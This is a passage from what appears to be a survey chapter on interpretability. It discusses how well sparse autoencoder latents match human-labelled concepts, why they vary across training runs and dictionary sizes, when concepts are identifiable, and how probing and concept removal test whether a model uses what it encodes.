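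Joining latents with OR works when they cover different cases of an attribute, such as narrow and wide stripes. It doesn't work for an example that Klotz and colleagues give, in which one latent responds to stripes and another to bellies. Identifying a striped belly requires AND, because OR would also accept a striped wing. This problem probably also affects their results for "orange upperparts", where three of the four pictures that most activated the matched latents showed birds with orange underparts. The latents had captured the colour but not its location. The matching score may therefore underestimate what several latents encode together.

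Reducing latents to "yes" or "no" also discards how strongly they activate. Klotz and colleagues do this deliberately, because they don't count a latent as a clean match if a person has to use its strength to tell several concepts apart. They also tried a matching method that uses the strengths, but it did worse in their second test, which measures how latents respond when an attribute changes.

### Comparing trained and untrained SAEs

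A larger SAE is more likely to contain a latent that matches an attribute by chance. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained SAEs with random weights got higher matching scores as their size increased from 128 to 4,096 latents. They therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size from each trained SAE's score.

This control also exposed weaknesses in older measures. One measures whether the pictures that activate a latent resemble one another. Its average over all latents was nearly the same for trained SAEs, untrained SAEs and random values, although its designers did not intend it for scoring a whole SAE. Another measures whether pictures close together in the original activations are also close in the latents, and the untrained SAE scored higher on it than the trained ones. Klotz and colleagues' matching score was clearly lower for the untrained SAE and the random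 values than for the trained SAEs.

For TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, and for both models, groups of latents matched the attributes better than single latents did. The step-by-step search matters because combining the latents with the highest individual scores adds their errors together. For a Matryoshka SAE with 2,048 latents trained on COCO, the ten latents with the highest individual scores jointly scored 0.16 above the untrained control, while the step-by-step search scored 0.40.

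On the bird photographs, even the best groups of latents scored well below linear probes that Klotz and colleagues trained on CLIP's activations. The probes had the advantage of learning from the attribute labels, but their success means that CLIP's activations contain information about the attributes that the SAEs did not isolate in a few latents. CLIP's own limits therefore can't explain the whole shortfall. The rarity of some attributes explains some of it. For example, very few of the birds have purple underparts, and none of the four pictures that most activated the latents for that attribute showed them.

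### Changing one attribute at a time

A latent can match a concept's labels without detecting the concept, as the trunk unit did in the zoo example. In one SAE, the latent that best matched COCO's "sports ball" label was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball. To tell whether the latent detects balls or tennis, a researcher needs to compare its activity on the same scene with and without the ball.

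Klotz and colleagues made such pairs with an image-editing model. For their synCUB dataset, the model changed one attribute of a bird, for example from a solid belly to a striped one, and kept the same bird, pose and background. The SUB pictures described earlier also have altered attributes, but they don't show the same bird before and after. For synCOCO, the model removed every object of one kind, such as umbrellas. Klotz and colleagues didn't add objects because many scenes have no plausible place for, say, a car.

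After discarding failed edits, Klotz and colleagues had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. People checked all the scene pairs, but only the bird pairs that an automatic classifier had flagged. When Klotz and colleagues later reviewed a sample of the unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so about one in ten unflagged pairs may be faulty.

The TAPAScore measures whether the matched latents respond to the edit in the right direction:

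TAPAScore = Δadd − Δrem.

Each group of latents counts as 1 if any member is active and as 0 otherwise. Δadd is the average change (after minus before) in the group for the attribute that an edit adds, and Δrem is the same average for the attribute it removes. For example, if four edits turn solid bellies into striped ones, and the "striped" group switches on in three of the pairs and stays the same in the fourth, Δadd is 0.75. If the "solid" group switches off in two pairs and stays the same in the others, Δrem is −0.5. The TAPAScore is then 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25, out of a maximum of 2. For synCOCO, Δadd is zero and the maximum is 1. A tennis latent that stays active after the ball is removed adds nothing to the score.

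Trained SAEs had positive scores, while the untrained SAE and the random values scored close to zero. A high score would mean little if the latents reacted to every edit, so Klotz and colleagues also checked the groups of latents for attributes that the edits did not change. These groups switched on or off in 12% of cases for the scenes and 21% for the birds. Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low, but in an explanation listing five unedited attributes of a bird, about one would change on average. Some of these changes may come from faulty edits, or from latents that several attributes share, such as a "yellow" latent used for both "yellow crown" and "yellow throat".

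As the SAEs grew, their match with the labels and their response to edits sometimes diverged. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for birds, the matching score rose until the SAE had 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, the matching score levelled off at around 512 to 1,024 latents, and the TAPAScore fell in larger SAEs of every type except Matryoshka. Choosing an SAE by its match with the labels could therefore yield latents that respond less reliably to the attributes themselves.

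Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, but the best size depended on the model and the type of SAE. With DINOv2, the declines were mostly milder, and larger Matryoshka SAEs responded better to the bird edits. The SAEs learned only from the training photographs in CUB or COCO. On the bird photographs, the larger BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed new images less accurately than the smaller ones, which suggests overfitting. The recommendation may not apply to SAEs with millions of latents trained on far more data.

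### SAEs against simpler methods in language models

If an SAE's latents match human concepts, they should be useful for detecting those concepts. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a tweet is happy or whether a named athlete plays basketball. For each task, they found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples and trained a linear probe on them. They compared these SAE probes with five standard methods that use the activations of Gemma 2 9B directly, including an ordinary linear probe and a small neural network.

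With so many tasks and SAEs, some SAE probe will beat the standard methods on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods would improve results. For each task, they selected the method that did best on one set of examples and scored only that method on another. Suppose an ordinary probe scores 0.90 on the first set and 0.91 on the second, while an SAE probe scores 0.92 and then 0.89. Their procedure would select the SAE probe, and the final score would be 0.02 lower than with the ordinary probe.

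The scores are AUCs, meaning the probability that a method ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example, so guessing gives 0.5. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe won the selection round in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average final score. SAE probes also didn't improve scores on average when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more in these difficult conditions, because a short list of meaningful latents might keep a probe from learning accidental patterns.

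Probes trained on latents often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test examples differed from the training examples. In one task, the probes had to detect the phrase "living room" in sentences whose language had been changed for the test. The eight latents that best separated the training examples included one for "mentions of living rooms" and another for "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". Using only the "mentions of living rooms" latent raised the AUC on the changed sentences by 0.024, so irrelevant latents caused part of the problem.

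*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for detecting concepts and for steering a model towards them. Its 500 concepts per task come from lists of descriptions of SAE latents for two Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote texts containing each concept. The detection test also includes texts that use a related word in another sense. For "river bank", such a text might mention a bank that lends money. One of the best detectors was the difference between average activations, the same simple method that Wenkmann and Garreau suggest for computing CAVs.

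In the steering test, the model answers a user's request while a method pushes it towards the concept. Another language model then rates from 0 to 2 how well the answer includes the concept, how well it addresses the request and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 3 / (½ + 1 + ½) = 1.5. A rating of 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, so an answer that only talks about the Golden Gate Bridge and ignores the request scores 0. Asking the model in the prompt to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning, and SAEs were not competitive in either test.

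Taking the concepts from descriptions of latents may not have favoured SAEs, because those descriptions can be wrong, and a latent with the wrong name may steer well towards something else. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives some support for this explanation. When latents were chosen and labelled with a supervised procedure, SAEs did nearly as well in *AxBench* as LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small number of extra weights. So at least part of the earlier failure came from how the latents were chosen and named, not from the SAEs' directions. However, a supervised procedure needs labels, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that they don't. Prompting had also already beaten finetuning in the original comparison.

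In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of learning a dictionary on 113 detection tasks, using the small language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. The methods' average AUC ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 when only the most informative latent was used for each task. Every method improved when the best five were used, and the range rose to 0.74 to 0.80. This fits Klotz and colleagues' finding that several latents match a human concept better than one does. Choi and colleagues' own method, designed to learn similar dictionaries each time it runs, did no better on these tasks than an ordinary TopK SAE. These results only compare dictionaries with one another, so they don't overturn the finding that ordinary probes do better than SAEs.

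### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues reply that a person supplies the concept in all these tasks, whereas SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified in advance. For example, a researcher who wants to learn which properties of a headline attract readers can't train a probe for those properties without already knowing what they are.

They give two reasons why simple methods do well with known concepts. An SAE's latents are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain more information about a concept than the activation does. And developers train language models to follow instructions, so prompts steer them effectively. The first reason is less convincing when there are few labelled examples, because a probe might then gain more from a short list of good candidate latents than it loses in information. But SAE probes didn't help in that case either.

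Their main evidence for discovery is a study of hypothesis generation led by Movva, one of the paper's authors. It starts with texts and a number for each text, such as headlines and how much engagement each received:

1. Train an SAE on embeddings of the texts (the list of numbers that a language model produces for each whole text).
2. Select the latents that best predict the engagement.
3. Have a language model name those latents, and turn each name into a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise receive more engagement".

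The alternatives included choosing directly from embedding entries, asking a language model for hypotheses, and using topic models or short word sequences. The SAE produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

An unreliable latent does less harm when used to suggest hypotheses than when used for detection. A latent that misses a third of the surprising headlines can still suggest the right idea, but a detector built on it would miss a third of its targets. Anyone with the hypothesis about surprise can then test it without the SAE by labeling the headlines directly. This test can't reveal useful concepts that the SAE never suggested, and it checks a claim about headlines, not about a model. A badly described latent could still lead to a true hypothesis about engagement, so these results support SAEs as a source of ideas more than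 as accurate descriptions of a model's concepts.

Other projects have used SAEs to compare models and examine training data. One found that the larger of two OLMo 2 language models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another looked for properties that predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and found that people often preferred toxic ones. Few people would have thought to test for the spelling difference, so it is the kind of case Peng and colleagues have in mind.

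Peng and colleagues' distinction between known and unknown concepts doesn't account for all the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find misleading correlations and poor labels in datasets, where the researcher doesn't know the problem in advance. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods then achieved similar results. Peng and colleagues point to recent successes with known concepts and don't rule out more. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts more important, for example because a developer who wants to steer a model usually knows what behaviour to aim for.

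### What the labels leave out

Like Broden, newer label sets leave out concepts that a model may represent. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an image classifier built to compute its answers from an SAE's latents. The paper compares these latents with PartImageNet, a dataset in which people outlined the parts of objects. One latent consistently responded to grass and another to helmets, but the annotators had outlined neither, so a test that measures the overlap between latents and outlines would count both as failures. For a minivan, the classifier had a latent for the windows, which the annotators had not outlined separately.

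Existing labels can also be wrong. Klotz and colleagues' method retrieved one picture for "striped breast" that clearly showed stripes but lacked that label, so a correct response counted as an error. They acknowledge that bad labels affect both of their tests, because the TAPAScore uses the groups of latents they selected using the labels.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues propose a consistency score that doesn't need labels. It checks whether a concept responds to similar things in different pictures, and uses DINOv2 to judge the similarity. For each picture, they find the pixels that contribute to the concept's activation and average DINOv2's representations of those pixels, giving more weight to the pixels that contribute more. The result is a list of numbers, *e*, that describes what the concept responded to. They then compare the pictures:

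consistency = Σ *s*ᵢ *s*ⱼ cos(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ).

The sum covers every pair of different pictures, in both orders, and *s*ᵢ is picture *i*'s share of the concept's total activation. If a concept is equally active on ten pictures, each share is 0.1 and there are 90 ordered pairs. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the consistency is 90 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45.

Whether a consistency of 0.45 is good depends on whether the photographs come from one class or many. Random regions in photographs of the same class already resemble one another, with an average consistency of 0.40, compared with almost zero for photographs from all classes. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues therefore subtract the consistency of a random concept from each concept's score. The example concept would score about 0.45 if it occurred across classes, but only 0.05 if the method had found it within a single class. On this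 measure, their SAE's concepts averaged 0.37, while the individual units of the original network averaged 0.09.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also asked 38 volunteers to rate how interpretable the concepts were. For every volunteer, concepts with higher consistency scores tended to get higher ratings, and for 20 volunteers the rank correlation was above 0.7. This suggests the score captures something people value, although the researchers note that they hadn't designed the study to test this.

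The score relies on DINOv2, so a latent that mixes grass and reeds could score well if DINOv2 represents them similarly, even if a botanist would distinguish them. The score also uses only images in which the concept is strongly active, generally the top 5%, so it would not reveal absorption.

A consistency score also cannot identify which human concept a latent matches. People chose the names "grass" and "helmet" after looking at the pictures. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to name some of their latents automatically, it correctly suggested "jerseys" for one that responded to sports shirts. For another, which they describe as "limbs", the best of its top three suggestions was "flexible".

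## Whether concept extraction has a unique answer

A discovered concept can match a human label well and still fail to appear when someone runs the method again. Suppose two auditors each train a sparse autoencoder on the same language model, and only one of them finds a latent for flattery. Neither can call their dictionary of latents the model's own list of concepts, and the auditor who found nothing can't conclude that the model has no such concept. This is a problem for researchers who hope to use sparse autoencoders to check that a model will never lie, which would require a complete list of the model's concepts (Paulo and Belrose, 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). Disagreement between runs also affects attempts to change a model, because the same change to a concept can alter the activations differently depending on which run supplied the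 concept (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026, *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*).

### Different random seeds

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on one layer of Pythia 160M. Both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only the seed differed.

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to pair latents between SAEs. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B.

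Training SAEs with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. Many of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent it was paired with in another SAE responded to letters inside longer words.

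Agreement fell as the SAEs got larger or used more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher among ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty than among TopK SAEs, which may help explain why earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs found matches for more than 90% of latents.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that each latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Their test was easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions.

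The unstable latents were active less often and responded more often to surface details, such as fragments of words. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to compensate for the difference in activity, and removing the unstable ones still worsened GPT-2's predictions much less. This is reassuring for average text, but a latent for a rare kind of deception could have little effect on average and still be the one an auditor needs.

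The individual directions changed from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of activation space. In the same way, two grids laid over a field at different angles can each locate every point in it. An unstable latent may therefore be one of many ways to describe something that the model does represent.

### Different dictionary sizes

If SAEs found the model's basic concepts, a larger SAE should keep the concepts of a smaller one and add those it missed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this on eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. They looked for what they call canonical units, which would be unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

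Researchers moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE probably already represented the same information, which is now added twice. The smallest SAE was incomplete, since 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest had no close counterpart in it, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

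The larger SAEs also contained latents that combined those of the smaller ones. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six latents and use two of them for a blue square. A larger one can learn nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and use only one at a time. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although they contain no new information and none of them represents "blue" on its own.

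To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of the first, representing each direction with about four of the second SAE's latents. The direction for "Einstein" split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time.

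This is good evidence that many latents have meaningful parts. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the other 45%. Someone also had to choose the second SAE's size, so there is no more reason to consider its latents basic units than the original ones. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

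### When the data cannot decide

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) separates three reasons two training runs might disagree. There may be too little data, training may not reach the best solution, or several solutions may be equally good.

More data helps. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that closely matched those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens rose from 2% after training on 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data already had similar reconstruction quality to the 500-million-token SAE, so that measure gave little indication of whether the latents had settled. However, even unlimited data cannot distinguish between solutions that fit equally well. Concepts are identifiable if the data and the method's assumptions allow only one answer, apart from harmless changes such as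 listing the concepts in a different order.

Suppose a layer has two numbers, which are simply the values of two concepts, *c*₁ and *c*₂. The values are independent and follow the standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. Plotted on a graph, the activations form a round cloud. Now rotate the axes by 45° to get two new concepts:

*c*₁′ = (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/√2 and *c*₂′ = (*c*₂ − *c*₁)/√2.

The values on the rotated axes are also independent and normally distributed. The activation (3, 1) has the values 3 and 1 on the old axes and 2.83 and −1.41 on the new ones, and either pair rebuilds it exactly. Any other angle would work too, because the cloud of activations is round. More data would confirm its shape more precisely but wouldn't single out one pair of axes.

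The ambiguity remains if a matrix *G* mixes the concepts into a larger layer. The distribution of the activations then depends on *G* only through *GG*ᵀ. Replacing *G* with *GR*, where *R* is a rotation, gives *GRR*ᵀ*G*ᵀ, which equals *GG*ᵀ because *RR*ᵀ is the identity matrix.

Now suppose each concept is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The activations form the four corners of a square, which doesn't look the same from every angle:

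| *c*₁ | *c*₂ | *c*₁′ | *c*₂′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The rotated concepts are no longer independent, since one is zero exactly when the other isn't. Assuming independence therefore rules them out, which is the principle behind independent component analysis (ICA). If the concepts are independent, at most one is Gaussian, and they mix linearly without losing information, then they are identifiable up to order, scale and sign.

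Sparsity can also remove the ambiguity. In the earlier example of superposition, the concepts "Korean", "recipe" and "citation" had directions 120° apart. If every text contains only one of them, all the activations lie along three lines. Rotated directions would miss those lines, so rebuilding an activation would take two concepts instead of one.

When up to *s* concepts can be active at once, the directions must satisfy a stronger condition, that no direction in any set of 2*s* is a linear combination of the others. Otherwise, two different sets of *s* concepts could give the same activation, because their difference would be a combination of up to 2*s* directions that sums to zero. If the condition holds and the data include every combination of *s* concepts with freely varying values, the concepts are identifiable up to order and scale.

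Squires and Ravikumar derive such results from one general theorem. They treat a rival list of concepts as a translation of the original list. The translated concepts must still satisfy the assumptions about concepts, such as independence, and combine into activations in an allowed way, such as linearly. The concepts are identifiable if only harmless translations meet both requirements. In the Gaussian example, every rotation meets both, so the concepts are not identifiable.

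Ordinary SAEs don't have this guarantee, because they encourage sparsity without ensuring that the directions satisfy the 2*s* condition. Even if a check after training shows that a dictionary satisfies it, the guarantee applies to the best solution with unlimited data, and training may stop at a different solution. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of SAE training, which are solutions that no small change can improve.

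### Assumptions about the shape of concepts

A method can give a unique answer only by assuming something about concepts, and if that assumption is wrong, the answer may be wrong too. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show that clustering, factorisation and SAEs all solve the same problem under different restrictions.

| Method | What it assumes | Where the assumption fails |
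|---|---|---|
| k-means | Each activation has one concept | Inputs that combine concepts |
| PCA | Concept directions are perpendicular | Concepts with similar directions |
| NMF | No values are negative | Layers with negative activations |
| SAE | Few concepts are active at once | Inputs with many concepts |
| ICA | Concept values are independent | Concepts that tend to occur together |

Concepts that form a hierarchy aren't independent, because a specific concept such as "tennis racket" always occurs with the more general concept "tennis". Chanin and colleagues found that SAEs absorb general concepts into specific ones in such hierarchies.

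Every method in the table also assumes that a concept corresponds to a single direction. Leask and colleagues mention earlier work that found the days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2's activations. A single direction can't represent a circle, because the week wraps around from Sunday to Monday. An SAE can place several latents around the circle, but nothing fixes their positions, so one run might put a latent on Monday and another might put one between Monday and Tuesday. Paulo and Belrose suggest that some differences between seeds arise this way, which would fit Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents cover a shared region.

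Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Concepts*, do not assume that concepts are straight directions. They take activations from 100,000 token positions, compress them to 50 dimensions while keeping neighbours together, and treat each dense region as a concept, whatever its shape. A token can belong partly to several concepts or to none.

Specht and colleagues then used the concepts to compare the layers of nine language models. For nearly every layer, the most similar other layer was an adjacent one, as expected, and it stood out more clearly than with linear methods. This suggests that the curved regions capture structure that linear comparisons show less clearly. But the typical set of concepts covered only about 45% of the tokens and treated the rest as noise. They also kept the random seed fixed, so the comparison doesn't show whether another run would find the same regions.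 Allowing curved concepts makes a method more flexible, which could leave it with more possible answers.

### Good scores without the right concepts

Nobody knows the true concepts of a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Each feature was a random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and about 20 were active at a time. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

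In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one input in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. For all four types, the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance in the activations. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 and explained about 67% of the variance. The data had a unique answer in this case. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certain to be linearly independent, so the 2*s* condition holds for inputs with up to 50 active features, and almost no input had more. The failures therefore suggest a problem with how the SAEs learn.

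On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random directions, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from their random starting points (to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). The best of these versions nearly matched the trained SAEs on the naming scores described earlier. On sparse probing, which tests whether a single latent can detect a given concept, they scored 0.69 against the trained SAEs' 0.72. They scored 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents can, for example, make a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French.

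No single version achieved both of these scores. The results for BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B show the differences:

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly fixed | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach a similarity of 0.6 to a real concept, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues partly addressed this by raising the minimum similarity to the starting point to 0.95, which reduces the maximum similarity to a real concept to about 0.31. The causal editing score then fell only to 0.68 and the sparse probing score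 to 0.64.

These results refute the common inference that an SAE with high scores must have found the model's features. They don't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing. Across several layers and models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better at sparse probing in 21 and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the evaluation methods rather than SAEs as such. Other tests may discriminate better. Klotz and colleagues' matching score, for example, distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones.

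### Making runs agree

One way to make an SAE more stable is to restrict the directions it can learn. Fel and colleagues require each direction in an archetypal SAE to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. If the only activations were (2, 0) and (0, 2), a direction could be (1, 1) or (0.5, 1.5), but not (3, 3) or (−1, 3). A relaxed version allows small departures from this rule.

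Fel and colleagues measured stability by pairing the directions from two runs and averaging the cosine similarities. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2's activations scored about 0.5. As a first approximation, the researchers took this to mean that half of the concepts stayed the same and half were unrelated, but it could also mean that all of them changed somewhat. Older factorisation methods were more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately. The relaxed archetypal SAE was about as stable as those methods and reconstructed as well as a standard SAE.

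Choi and colleagues blame the SAE's simple encoder, whose errors distort the dictionary during training. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with many small steps that improve the latents' values for each activation. It then recalculates the values of the active latents without the sparsity penalty. It also penalises active directions that are nearly identical.

Choi and colleagues tested ConSDL on artificial data with up to 12,288 known concepts. It recovered nearly all of them in 16 settings, including some where the directions TopK found had an average similarity of only 0.18 to the true ones. This supports the view that a poor training method can miss an answer that the data determine.

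The gains were smaller on real activations from two image models and two small language models. Dictionaries from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84, 17.6% above the average for six types of SAE but only 1.9% above the best. Agreement between the latents' values improved more, to 0.78, which was 13.3% above the best SAE. The extra steps slow training, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

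Gerasimov and colleagues instead combined the results of several ordinary runs. They pooled the directions, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations nearly as well as a standard one and contained more stable latents.

Agreement between runs is useful but doesn't prove that the concepts are right. PCA normally gives the same directions for the same data, yet Zhang and colleagues found its concepts the hardest for people to recognise. In Choi and colleagues' artificial data, dictionaries that agreed more were usually closer to the truth (a correlation of 0.90), but those data fit the assumption of sparse, straight directions. The concepts ConSDL finds also depend on the size of the dictionary. A small dictionary had a single latent for golden retrievers, while a larger one had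 six, for features such as fur, tails and puppies.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a unique answer may exist despite this variation. They assume that a model builds every activation from a few features in a large fixed set, and that the features' directions are distinct enough to recover their values. If the data also include every combination of that many features, with freely varying strengths, the set is unique in a strong sense. No other set can rebuild every activation with fewer active features, and any smaller set needs at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

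The theorem is consistent with the example of the nine coloured shapes, which needed only one active latent instead of two, because that example gives every blue square the same proportions of "blue" and "square". If those strengths vary, a latent with the direction (1, 1) can rebuild (2, 2) but not (2, 1), so the combined latents no longer suffice. How well the theorem applies therefore depends on how freely concepts vary in real data. Requiring every combination is demanding, since few texts are about both jazz and plate tectonics.

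A second theorem concerns SAEs too small to hold every feature. With suitable sparsity and varied enough data, they should learn the most common features first and add rarer ones as they grow. This would explain why two SAEs can differ without conflicting. The theorem also fits evidence from Korznikov and colleagues that SAEs recover common features best, and from Gerasimov and colleagues that stable latents are active more often.

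Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn whole texts into embeddings, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text had matches for 26–59% of their directions, while PCA usually had matches for none and never for more than 15%.

The theory also predicts that general concepts lost through splitting will return in larger SAEs. A latent for words starting with "a" did become less accurate as the SAEs grew, then improved at the largest sizes. When the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, the drop in accuracy disappeared. Splitting may therefore result partly from allowing too few active latents.

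These findings make it harder to dismiss SAE latents as accidents of training. They are compatible with Leask and colleagues' results, because a larger dictionary can keep most of a smaller one's latents and still add many new ones. But the theory predicts only that "many" features will match, so a result of 40% instead of 70% might also have counted as a success. A stricter test would require predicting which latents persist and at what dictionary size each missing one appears.

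## Whether the model uses the concepts it encodes

A concept that appears in every training run may still not affect the model's answers. Saying that a model "has" a concept could mean that a probe can detect it in the activations, that changing it would change the output, or that the model relies on it for ordinary inputs.

Suppose one layer of a sports-car classifier stores two values for each photograph, "low roof" and "red", both between 0 and 1. The rest of the network computes

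score = 2 × low roof + max(0, red − 5).

A probe can read both values perfectly, and changing either one can change the score. For example, setting "red" to 10 adds 5. But "red" never exceeds 1 in a real photograph, so the second term is always zero there. The classifier therefore relies only on the roof, and repainting a car doesn't change its score.

As with AlphaZero's chess concepts, a successful probe shows only that the concept can be read from the network's activations. The probe would be just as accurate if no later layer used the concept.

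### What the probe itself learns

Even readability needs checking, since a powerful probe may learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. Their probes labelled each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "cat" might always be number 7. Because these labels follow no rule, a probe can only memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

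| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe is no better at the real task than the others, but it's much better at memorising, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The control can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may do better on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

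### Removing a concept

Control tasks help researchers choose a probe, but they don't test whether the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by removing a concept from the activations and measuring the damage. If *w* is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the activation without it is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*.

For the activation (2, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0.8), *h* · *w* is 2, so *h*′ is (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6). Since *h*′ has no component along *w*, the old probe can no longer use it to predict the concept.

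A probe may still be able to find the concept in other directions. Elazar and colleagues therefore used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a new probe on what is left, removes that probe's directions too, and repeats until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Because removing any directions might harm the model, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

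They applied the method to the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. When no words were hidden, BERT identified 94% of the words from the intact activations.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
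| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

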